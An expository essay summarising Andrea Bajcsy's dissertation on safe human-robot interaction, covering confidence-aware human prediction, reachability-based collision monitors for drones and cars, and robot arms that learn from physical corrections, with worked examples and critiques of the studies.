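# Andrea Bajcsy's dissertation "Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction"

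## The dissertation's question and the tools it uses

Andrea Bajcsy's *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) is a doctoral dissertation in electrical engineering and computer sciences from the University of California, Berkeley. It is about how robots that share space with people, such as autonomous cars, small drones and household robot arms, can stay safe while they learn about the people around them. Anca Dragan and Claire Tomlin advised the work. Seven of the ten chapters present research. They are grouped into three parts and based largely on papers that Bajcsy wrote with colleagues.

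A self-driving car has to predict where a pedestrian will go, because waiting to see would leave it too little time to plan its own path. To predict, it needs a human model, which is a mathematical description of how a person chooses actions. Engineers increasingly build these models from data, but people differ from one another and from one day to the next, and no dataset covers everything they do. Bajcsy's examples are a pedestrian playing soccer at the side of a San Francisco street and someone who deliberately blocks traffic. If a robot relies on its model without checking it, it can confidently plan a path through the spot where a person is about to be.

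Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it, so Bajcsy has the robot monitor its own model. In a research statement with the same title as the dissertation, Bajcsy (2021) called the goal "introspective robots", meaning robots that can assess when their learned human models can be trusted. This requires tools from machine learning and control theory.

### A model of how people choose

Both fields describe movement in much the same way. The state, x, is a minimal list of numbers that captures the situation, and the control, u, is what an agent chooses at each moment. The dynamics, f, give the rate at which the state changes, ẋ = f(x, u). Bajcsy's running example is a pedestrian crossing a room. The state is the person's floor coordinates, and the control is the direction of walking. Under the dynamics, the person either moves in that direction at about 1 metre per second or stands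 still. A car's state also includes its heading, because a driver cannot change it instantly, and the control is the rate of turning.

Dynamics describe what a person can do. What they will probably do takes a further assumption, and the one Bajcsy uses most is the noisily rational model, which has roots in econometrics and mathematical psychology. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but never certain:

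P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; θ))

The denominator sums over every action u′ available to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. Q is the value, under the reward that the robot's designers assume, of taking action u now and acting as well as possible afterwards. θ determines that reward. It may be a pedestrian's destination, or a set of weights on features, which are measured aspects of a task such as distance from obstacles. β sets how closely the person's behaviour follows the assumed reward.

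A small calculation shows what β does. Suppose a pedestrian stands 5 metres from a door and can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or back. In Bajcsy's pedestrian example, Q is minus the distance walked in the step, minus the distance still to go. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Step | Q | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −5.0 | 25% | 26% | 56% | over 99.9% |
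| Left or right (each) | −6.1 | 25% | 25% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Away from the door | −7.0 | 25% | 24% | 8% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0, the reward has no influence and every step is equally likely. When β is very large, the model predicts that the person will almost always take the best step. Bajcsy and colleagues use 0.05 and 10 as the fixed low and high settings in their pedestrian experiments. Because β multiplies Q, its size is meaningful only relative to the units of Q. If the room is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the same behaviour needs a β one hundred times smaller.

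Researchers usually call β a rationality coefficient, which implies that a person who departs from the prediction has made a mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that the model is more often wrong. The person may be avoiding something the robot cannot detect, or walking to a destination the designers didn't include. They therefore rename β "model confidence". The formula stays the same, but a planner can now treat a low β as a sign that the robot's forecast is unreliable.

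The dissertation derives the exponential from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out a person's reward from demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method selects the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrations' average feature values and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. In the solution, each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted features. Many other curves would also favour better actions, but the exponential is the least committal choice given the features. The derivation does not establish that the features are the right ones.

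A robot can consider several values of θ at once and update their probabilities as it watches. The values it can consider form its hypothesis space, and if the truth lies outside that space, the robot has a problem called misspecification. Because the probabilities must add up to one, some value will look best even if all of them fit badly. Bajcsy points out that such methods weigh which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

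The noisily rational model is one way to forecast people's behaviour. Another is to project a person's current velocity forward, and a third is to train neural networks on large collections of recorded behaviour, which Bajcsy describes as particularly popular in industry. The dissertation mostly uses low-dimensional noisily rational models, though Bajcsy holds that misspecification is a problem for every kind of model.

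### Everywhere a person could be

Control theory offers a way to plan without guessing a person's goal, reward or β. The forward reachable set contains every state that a person could reach within a given time, whatever they choose to do. For a pedestrian who walks at up to 1 metre per second, it is a disc with a radius of 1 metre after one second and 2 metres after two. A robot that stays outside the disc at every moment of its plan cannot hit the person, as long as the person doesn't exceed the assumed speed.

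Avoiding the whole disc leaves a robot little space to move. In Bajcsy's example, a pedestrian shares a square room, 3.66 metres on a side, with a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. If the person stands in the middle, the disc reaches the walls in 1.8 seconds and the corners in 2.6. The reachable set then covers the whole floor, and because the example also forbids the drone to fly over the person's head, no safe position remains. The drone therefore cannot plan three seconds ahead, even if the person is walking calmly to the door. The same problem arose in the hardware test of chapter 6. When a small wheeled robot planned around a pedestrian's full forward reachable set, the only path it could find took it out of the test area.

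Part of this caution is an artefact of the method. The forward reachable set does not account for the robot's ability to react later, so the robot's initial plan must already be safe for every position the person might occupy by the end of the plan.

### Collision avoidance as a game

The second tool from control theory, unlike the first, accounts for the robot's reactions. It treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a collision within a given time if the person acts in the worst way for the robot that the dynamics allow.

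To compute it, engineers first define a function ℓ(x) that is positive when the robot and the person are safely apart and zero or negative when they are too close. They then work backwards from the end of the time horizon, where the value V equals ℓ. In discrete steps the rule is:

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H), t + 1) }

Here u_R is the robot's control and u_H is the person's. The robot picks the action that keeps the future as safe as possible, and the person responds with the most harmful action. The outer minimum makes a collision count even if the robot later escapes. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or less. In continuous time, the same calculation becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The computation needed to solve it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables,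 which is one reason the dissertation's human models are simple.

The calculation also gives the best escape action in every state, which makes a safety monitor possible. The robot's ordinary planner, which may be an unverified neural network, controls the robot while the state is outside the tube. At the boundary, the monitor overrides the planner with the escape action. Control theorists call this arrangement least restrictive because the monitor intervenes only when waiting longer would void the safety guarantee.

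Suppose the drone flies at 0.25 metres per second on an open floor, and coming within 0.3 metres of the person counts as a collision. A person walking at 1 metre per second straight at the fleeing drone gains 0.75 metres each second, so over a two-second horizon the tube is a disc of radius 1.8 metres around the person. At 2 metres the drone may hover, or even drift closer, because it can still get away in time. A planner that avoids the forward reachable set would reject hovering there for two seconds, because the person could walk 2 metres in that time.

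The game is still too pessimistic for ordinary life. Few pedestrians are trying to hit a drone, but a monitor built on the assumption that they are will take over whenever somebody walks past. The problem is worse on the road, where an autonomous car that ignores the chance that another driver will make room cannot merge in front of them. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. But any assumption that the person will be reasonable weakens the safety guarantee in the rare case where they are not. Bajcsy's dissertation centers on this trade-off.

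### Treating learning as something that moves

The two traditions are closely related because, as long as β is finite, the noisily rational model gives every possible action a nonzero probability. A robot that avoids every state with a probability above zero therefore avoids the whole forward reachable set. Raising the threshold shrinks the forbidden region towards the places where the person is most likely to go under the model. The choice of threshold should depend on how well the model has been predicting the person's actions.

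Bajcsy generalises from this to her central claim, that "safe interaction requires treating robot learning algorithms as dynamical systems", with human data as the control input. In classical control theory, the state consists of physical quantities such as positions, speeds and angles. When a robot learns during an encounter, its estimate of the person also changes and affects what the robot does next, so Bajcsy adds that estimate to the state. The learning rule determines how the estimate changes in response to the person's behaviour.

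The pedestrian from the table can illustrate this, with door A 5 metres ahead, door B 5 metres to the left, β set to 1, and the robot initially giving each door a probability of 50%. The robot learns by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each door's probability by the probability of the observed step given that door, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A step towards A raises the probability of A from 50% to 75%. A first step to the right, towards neither door, would raise it from 50% to 71%, because someone going to B is less likely to step directly away from B than someone going to A is to step sideways. If the person is heading for a third door on the right, that step makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

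Once the estimate is treated as a state, we can use reachability analysis to ask which estimates the robot could reach from its current one, which human actions would lead it there, and how long that would take. Bajcsy cautions that calling human data the "control" does not mean that the robot controls the person.

The dissertation states this claim in a stronger and a weaker form. The introduction uses "requires", while the abstract uses "enables", as does Harvard SEAS's *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the engineering school's notice for a talk by Bajcsy that February. The research chapters consist of working examples, which can support "enables". Supporting "requires" would take an argument that no other approach could make interaction safe.

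### What each part does

Part I, chapters 3 to 6, is about moving around people when the human model may be wrong. In chapter 3, a robot estimates β from a person's movements and plans more cautiously when β falls. This chapter draws on work with Jaime Fisac, David Fridovich-Keil, Sylvia Herbert, Steven Wang, Tomlin and Dragan. Chapter 4, with Ran Tian, Liting Sun, Masayoshi Tomizuka and Dragan, applies the idea to drivers who respond to one another, and chapter 5 applies it to several robots among several people. Chapter 6 instead uses the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions.

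Part II is a single chapter, written with Anand Siththaranjan, Tomlin and Dragan. It takes the central claim most literally, computing what a robot could learn about a person and how long that would take, in the best and worst cases.

Part III moves from avoiding contact with people to learning from it. Chapter 8, joint work with Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Dragan, treats a push on a robot arm as a correction that carries information about what the person wants. Chapter 9 builds on work led by Andreea Bobu and covers what the arm should do when none of its hypotheses explains the push. The main danger in this part is that the robot learns the wrong behavior, rather than that it hits someone. In one household task, the robot repeatedly misread Bajcsy's corrections, learned to carry coffee mugs at an angle and spilled the coffee. In the closing chapter, Bajcsy uses this episode to ask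 what the right notion of safety is when robots work with people.

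## Predicting people's movements when the model may be wrong

In chapter 3 of the dissertation, a quadcopter has to cross a room while a pedestrian walks to a goal. The drone knows the goal but cannot detect the coffee spilled on the floor, which the pedestrian steps around. If the drone's β is fixed at a high value, it keeps predicting a straight walk to the goal however far the person strays. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed that the drone treat each unexpected step as evidence about its model, so that its predictions spread out as its estimate of β falls.

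### Estimating β from each step

The robot has to finish its calculation before the person's next step, so it cannot search over every possible β. The dissertation's drone considers only five values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and starts by giving each the same probability. It measures how the person has moved, works out which action u would produce that movement, and updates the probability b(β) of each value by Bayes' rule:

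b_new(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ) b(β′)

P is the noisily rational model, and the sum runs over the values of β that the robot considers.

A constructed example shows the effect. Suppose a person has three possible actions, with Q equal to 0, −1 and −2, and β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3. The robot then sees the person take the action with Q = −1.

| Action | Q | Chance if β = 0.1 | Chance if β = 3 | Forecast before | Forecast after |
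|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 37% | 95% | 66% | 44% |
| Middle (observed) | −1 | 33% | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| Worst | −2 | 30% | 0.2% | 15% | 26% |

The middle action is far more likely under the low β, so observing it raises the probability of the low value from 50% to about 88%. The predicted chance of the middle action at the next step then rises from 19% to 30%. The predicted chance of the worst action also rises, from 15% to 26%, although the person has not taken it. This happens because the robot now has less confidence in its model of this person, so it assigns a higher probability to every unexpected action.

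Confidence in the model is easier to lose than to regain, which is the right asymmetry for a safety method. If the person had taken the best action instead, the probability of the low β would have fallen only from 50% to 28%. After the middle action, it takes two best actions in a row to make the two values roughly equally probable again. With three actions available, a best action can favour a high β over a low one by a factor of three at most, but there is no limit to how strongly a bad action can count against a high β.

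A long stretch of predictable walking creates a different problem. After 20 best actions, the example's robot would put the probability of the low β at about one in 180 million, and the person would have to take the middle action ten times in a row to bring the two values level. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by letting β drift. Between observations, the robot mixes a small share, ε, of its starting belief b₀ back into its current one:

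b(β) ← (1 − ε) b(β) + ε b₀(β)

Recent observations therefore count for more than old ones. When ε is 0.1, the probability of the low β is at least 5% before each step, and a single middle action raises it to at least 27%.

The dissertation is not always consistent about how β and ε behave. By its own formulas, β falls when the model fails, and a larger ε makes the robot forget faster. But in some passages β rises when the model fails, and in one a small ε speeds up the adaptation.

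If the robot doesn't know the person's goal either, it can run the same update over pairs of β and θ. In the earlier example of the unknown third door, one step raised the robot's belief in door A to 71%. If the robot also considers a β of 0.05, the same step raises that belief only to 58% and raises the probability of the low β from 50% to 65%, which indicates that neither goal explains the step well.

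### Choosing a path

The robot forecasts the person's movements by applying the human model repeatedly. It uses the action probabilities at the person's current position to compute a distribution over positions one step ahead, then uses the action probabilities at each of those positions to compute the next distribution, and so on. It does this for each β and averages the results, weighting each by the probability it currently assigns to that β.

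The planner then checks every point on a candidate path against the forecast for the time the drone would reach it. It adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the person would be too close, and rejects the point if the total exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. The person is too close if the drone is inside a square with 0.3-metre sides centred on them, enlarged by a margin for the drone's flying errors. The margin comes from FaSTrack, a method that computes in advance the furthest that wind and simplifications in the planner's model could push the drone off its path.

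The 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole path. The planner estimates a path's overall risk as the risk at its most dangerous moment. An exact calculation would require the probability of every trajectory the person might follow, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If a path has 20 moments with a 1% risk each, the planner estimates its risk as 1%, but the chance of a collision along the way could be anything from 1% to 20%. Treating the moments as independent would give 18%. Bajcsy and colleagues reject that assumption as too pessimistic, because someone who is clear of the drone now will probably still be clear a fraction of a second later. They acknowledge that their approximation may be optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

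The threshold also means that a wider forecast doesn't always make the robot more careful. A person who is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc of 2-metre radius has only a 0.7% chance of being in a given 0.3-metre square. Without the margin for flying errors, every point in the disc would fall below the 1% threshold, and the planner would treat the whole area as safe when the person's position was most uncertain. Actual low-β forecasts are not that flat, but the dissertation shows the same tendency. The further ahead the robot predicts, the smaller the share of the forward reachable set that exceeds the threshold. Bajcsy suggests using this share as a guide when choosing the threshold and how often to replan.

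Fisac and colleagues described their result as a "probabilistic safety certificate", but Bajcsy writes in the dissertation that the method cannot provide a strong certificate. Bajcsy adds that even a guarantee for one plan would not ensure that a safe plan exists the next time the robot replans. The method is also limited to simple dynamics, because it divides the person's possible states into a grid.

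### Tests with recorded walks

To test the method, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a quadcopter that inferred β with one that fixed β at 0.05 and another that fixed it at 10, and measured how close each came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
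| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Known goal, undetected coffee spill | Generally larger with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The coffee spill result best supports the method, because the adaptive drone kept further away from people and still arrived sooner. Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β is both safer and more efficient when the person has an unmodelled goal, but in that case the measurements show only a gain in time. Surprisingly, the drone with β fixed at 0.05, which should have been more cautious, came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive drone did. The threshold effect described above may be part of the reason, though the team did not test this.

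Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the drone. This matches the human model, which assumes that people ignore the robot, but the test did not cover what happens when someone hesitates or dodges. In a separate live demonstration, the team flew a small Crazyflie quadcopter around a walking person. This showed that the system can run in real time on hardware, but the team made no measured comparison. Both the recordings and the flight relied on a motion capture system, which locates people far more precisely than a drone's own sensors would.

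Chapter 5 extends the approach to several robots and people. It includes a live demonstration with two quadcopters and two pedestrians, and a simulation with five robots and ten pedestrians. When people move around one another in ways the model leaves out, the approach relies on falling confidence in the model to make the robots cautious.

### A safety monitor that adapts to other drivers

Leaving the robot out of the human model is a bigger problem when cars have to merge. Chapter 4 is based on *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which treats the encounter as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses a trajectory expecting the other car to adapt, and the follower adapts. Unlike in the collision game, each driver has their own goals, such as making progress, driving smoothly and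 avoiding a crash. The team learned the weights on these goals from recorded traffic.

The robot car has to infer from the last two seconds of driving which role the human driver has taken, and whether the game describes them at all. It updates a joint belief over the role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. From this belief it calculates how likely the driver is to follow each of a set of trajectories, and drops those with a probability below 0.001. It then finds the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining trajectories, and looks up the backward reachable tube for a driver who stays within those limits.

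The monitor still computes the worst case, but over a smaller range of driver actions. If the driver seems to be giving way, the range no longer includes hard acceleration, so the tube shrinks and the robot can merge. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls, the trajectories become almost equally likely, and the tube grows back towards its full size. For this to work, the cut-off has to be lower than one divided by the number of trajectories. Otherwise, when all the trajectories are equally likely, the robot would rule out every one of them instead of none.

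Tian and colleagues compared this adaptive monitor with one that always uses the full tube. They ran 20 simulated interactions for each type of driver in each setting. The override rate below measures how much of the time the monitor took control from the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
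| Plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Unmodelled: drives with constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who played the game, the adaptive monitor intervened much less often. With unmodelled drivers, it was almost as cautious as the full tube, as intended. There were no collisions in these tests, but 20 interactions are too few to reveal much about rare events. A monitor with a true collision rate of 10% would have about a one-in-eight chance of completing 20 interactions without one.

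Two further tests show what the game and β each contribute. When the team kept the game but removed β, 25% of the roundabout interactions with unmodelled drivers ended in a collision. The override rate was only 11.3, because the monitor kept ruling out manoeuvres that the drivers were making. When the team instead kept β and used a human model that doesn't account for the robot, there were no collisions with drivers who played the game, but the override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. The game therefore makes the monitor less intrusive, and β protects the robot when the game is the wrong model. These tests are the most direct evidence in Part I that estimating confidence can prevent collisions.

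The team also replayed 200 real traffic interactions between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive tube was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. Human drivers still entered the smaller tube, so the monitor remains more cautious than people. Because the recorded cars could not respond to the monitor, this test measures how cautious it is, not how well it prevents crashes.

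The adaptive monitor offers a weaker guarantee than the original. The full tube covers anything the driver can physically do, but the smaller tube protects the robot only while the driver stays within the predicted range. If a driver gives way for two seconds and then accelerates, the robot may already be inside the full tube by the time β has fallen. None of the simulated drivers changed their behaviour in this way.

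### Confidence in large learned predictors

Bajcsy and colleagues suggested extending their confidence estimates to other predictors, which could include the neural networks popular in industry. Several groups came close to this in 2025 and 2026, but none inferred β for a large learned predictor. One obstacle is that β multiplies Q, and a network that predicts trajectories directly has no Q.

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) supports adapting hand-written models. Its method estimated a parameter similar to β during the encounter and predicted movements better than methods that used a fixed value. Their predictions were too cautious when the fixed value was too low and overconfident when it was too high.

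Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used β itself in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They ran the calculation on a graphics processor, producing about 125 forecasts a second for one person, and steered a wheeled robot among up to five people. They reported near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. To fix this, they ruled out fast movement by anyone standing still, which adds back an assumption that someone could violate. They also found that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for.

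*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned predictor, a neural network called LAformer. The planner adjusts the network's forecasts by modeling the interaction between the cars as a game. It then sets its confidence in the adjusted forecast by estimating whether that forecast or the original better matches what each driver does. In simulation, this confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially during lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores. Because the estimate only compares the two forecasts, the planner falls back on the original when confidence in the adjusted one is low, even if the original is also wrong.

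A more direct check is to monitor the network's errors. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that a learned predictor can fail while its forecasts look plausible and its reported uncertainty does not rise. Even in normal traffic, its errors alternate between low and high periods, so a few large errors do not prove that it has failed. Their detector accumulates evidence across errors and flags when their pattern departs from what is normal for that predictor. On three real driving datasets it outperformed earlier detectors, but when set to catch 95% of abnormal cases, it flagged 24% of normal ones on highways and 39% in dense urban traffic. It can also score a forecast only after the predicted period has passed, whereas β can change after a single step. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for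 Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this area as underexplored.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) has the nearest counterpart to β for pedestrians. Its system keeps a running estimate of the size of its prediction errors for each person and each number of steps ahead, and uses it to limit how much wrong predictions harm the robot's decisions. This estimate differs from β, which measures how well an assumed reward explains the person's movements. The system works with both learned and simple predictors.

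Fisac has since applied the same principle to a robot's confidence in its own driving. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) makes a safety filter stricter whenever a learned racing policy encounters unfamiliar sensor readings. In simulations where the track was more slippery than the filter assumed, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with a permissive filter. It completed all 60 with either a strict filter or the adaptive one, and was half a second faster per lap with the adaptive one. However, the confidence score could not detect the loss of grip. It fell at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and the filter's assumption about grip also failed there.

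## Learning from physical corrections without learning the wrong thing

In chapters 8 and 9 of the dissertation, a person stands beside a robot arm that is carrying a cup and pushes the arm when they don't like what it is doing. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while the person is pushing and then return to their original path, so the person has to push again. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind chapter 8, assumes instead that people usually push a robot because its objective is wrong. A push is then evidence about θ, the weights that the person gives to features such as the cup's height or tilt.

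### From a push to a new plan

The arm starts with a guess at θ and plans the path with the lowest cost, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. When someone pushes the arm, it first estimates the path that the person would have preferred. The push acts at a single moment, so the arm spreads its effect over the neighbouring points and keeps the start and end fixed:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

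Here ξ_R is the planned path, U is the push, μ sets how far the path bends, and A sets how the bend spreads. The arm then adds up each feature along both paths, giving Φ(ξ_H) and Φ(ξ_R), and changes its weights in proportion to the difference:

new θ = old θ − α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The step size, α, sets how much the arm learns from one push. If the push lowers a feature's value, the arm infers that the feature is costly and raises its weight. It then replans its path with the new weights while the task is still under way. This is the rule in chapter 9, which uses cost weights. Chapter 8 uses reward weights, so its rule has a plus sign, but the arm behaves the same way.

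An arm that changes its weights after someone pushes it closer to one table will also move closer to the next table. In a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, an arm that learned this way avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. An arm that only bent its path needed more pushes.

The rule is a fast approximation. Ideally, the arm would keep a probability for every possible θ and use all of them to plan, but that takes too long while somebody is pushing, so it keeps only its single best estimate. In a simple simulation with a person who behaved as the model assumes, the rule's regret (the loss compared with ideal behaviour) was 0.62, against 0.55 for a slower method that kept the probabilities. That method was also an approximation, so the gap between the rule and the ideal response may be larger.

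### One feature at a time

People rarely change only what they mean to, because an arm with seven joints is awkward to push. Suppose someone pushes the cup down towards the table and accidentally tips it a little. The weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1.

| Feature | Planned path | After the push | Change | New weight, all at once | New weight, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
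| Height | 6 | 4 | −2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Tilt | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |

The arm has correctly learned to penalise height. But the weight on tilt is negative, so tilting now lowers the cost and the arm will favour paths that tip the cup. Four pushes like this one would bring the weight to −0.2, and the person would have to make further corrections to undo it.

Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct one feature. The arm updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, though it can still learn about other features from other pushes. Which feature changed most depends on the units. If the designers measured tilt on a scale ten times finer, it would change by 5 instead of 0.5, and the arm would update the weight for tilt instead of the one for height. The team therefore scales all the features to the same range.

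### Two studies with a robot arm

In the first user study, ten people with technical backgrounds worked with a learning arm and with one that only yielded and returned to its path. They had to get the arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and steer it around a laptop. They did each task twice with each arm. To measure errors against a known target, the researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand.

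With the learning arm, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the target than with an arm that could not learn (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the arm understood them was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other. They did not find the learning arm easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". Because the other arm could not learn, the study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but not how good this particular learning rule is.

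The second study compared the two versions of the rule. Twelve people corrected an arm that planned its motion by weighting path length, cup tilt and distance from the table. In one task only the table weight was wrong, and in the other both the table and cup weights were.

| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match to the correct weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
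| Cup tilt after learning | One at a time more accurate | One at a time more accurate |
| Table distance after learning | All at once more accurate | One at a time more accurate |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When only the table weight was wrong, the all-at-once arm learned it more accurately than the one-at-a-time arm (p < 0.001), possibly because some pushes tipped the cup more than they lowered it. The one-at-a-time arm would have discarded the information about height in those pushes, which the all-at-once arm used.

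Participants thought that the one-at-a-time arm interpreted their corrections better and needed less undoing. But the researchers had told them which version they were using and how it worked, which could have influenced their answers. The versions did not differ significantly overall in how closely the arm's actual movements matched the target. The benefit was in what the arm had learned by the end, which would matter more if it repeated the task.

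### Corrections that no feature explains

Learning one feature at a time helps only if the arm has a feature for what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu et al., 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes an arm because she wants it to stay further from her body. The arm has no feature for distance from people. It detects that the push also changed its distance from the table, and wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Updating only the feature that changed most would not prevent this, because the arm can only choose among the features it has.

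The same problem may explain the tilted mugs and spilled coffee in Bajcsy's household task. Bajcsy does not describe the individual pushes, but links the episode to people teaching a robot about something it has no feature for. An accidental tilt, as in the table above, could have the same result. In either case, if the arm learns the wrong thing from each correction, more corrections make its behavior worse.

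Chapter 9 is based on Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. It applies model confidence from the pedestrian work to pushes. If no value of θ explains a push well, β should be low, and the arm should learn little from that push.

A full update over β and θ would be too slow during a push, so the arm uses a shortcut. For each feature, it calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the feature by the same amount. It then compares this with the actual push, u:

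β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. The less effort the person appears to have wasted, the higher β is. Suppose the arm's model includes only height, and somebody pushes the arm with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. A push of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the formula is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways force had been only 1, the difference would have been 10 − 9 = 1, and β would have been 16 times as high. The large sideways force suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower cup.

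The arm cannot tell from the number alone whether β is low enough to matter. To calibrate it, the team recorded corrections by 12 people who had been told which feature to change, then computed β with that feature either included in the arm's list or left out. β was significantly higher when the list included the feature (p = 0.0017). From these recordings, the arm can estimate the probability, p, that one of its features explains a new push, and shrink its update accordingly:

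new θ = old θ − α p [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If p is 1, this is the original rule. If p is 0.1, the height weight in the earlier example rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2. The smaller update still doesn't identify what the person wanted, but it makes the arm less likely to learn something false.

### Does learning less help?

The team tested this in another 12-person study. Each participant worked with an arm that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. Participants corrected either the cup's height or its tilt, and the arm had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. They did not know how the two methods worked, which makes their ratings more trustworthy than those in the earlier comparison.

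| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (distance from the target behaviour) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the arm that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That fits the method, which limits incorrect learning from a misunderstood push without working out what the person meant.

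Bobu and colleagues took the results in the right-hand column as support for their hypothesis that estimating β is "not inferior" when the arm has the right feature, but a non-significant difference cannot establish that. The p-value of 0.9991 means that the two averages were almost identical in this sample, not that a study of 12 people measured them precisely. If the margin of error were 10 points of regret either way, the true difference could be several points despite the same p-value. To show that the method is not inferior, the team would have had to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, and then show that the data ruled out a larger one. A real difference is even harder to rule out for the movement of the weights, where the p-value was 0.1584.

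The test conditions were also close to the calibration conditions. Height and tilt were among the features used to calibrate β, and the objects and the person stayed in the same places throughout. An arm in a home would encounter new features and layouts, and the team had no automatic way to recalibrate β.

### When a wrong explanation fits well

Although a low β is a useful warning, a high β does not prove that the arm has interpreted the push correctly. The more features the arm has, the more likely one is to line up with any given push by chance. In the example with a sideways force of 4, an arm that also had a feature for distance from a laptop on that side might attribute the push to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem. With a rich hypothesis space, the arm may mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's push, and only many varied corrections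 can expose the error.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a more general version of this point. If a person's behaviour gives every action some probability, some reward always explains it perfectly under the maximum-entropy model, but that reward may not be the person's own. An arm that could represent every reward could therefore explain any such behaviour, and β would no longer work as a test.

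Correlated features can cause the same error even when the arm has only a few features. Bobu and colleagues also tested their method on full demonstrations, where there is time to update β and θ together. They asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, but the arm had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, some of the paths happened to stay away from a laptop. Given one of these paths, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had ignored the laptop, but the laptop remained the favoured explanation.

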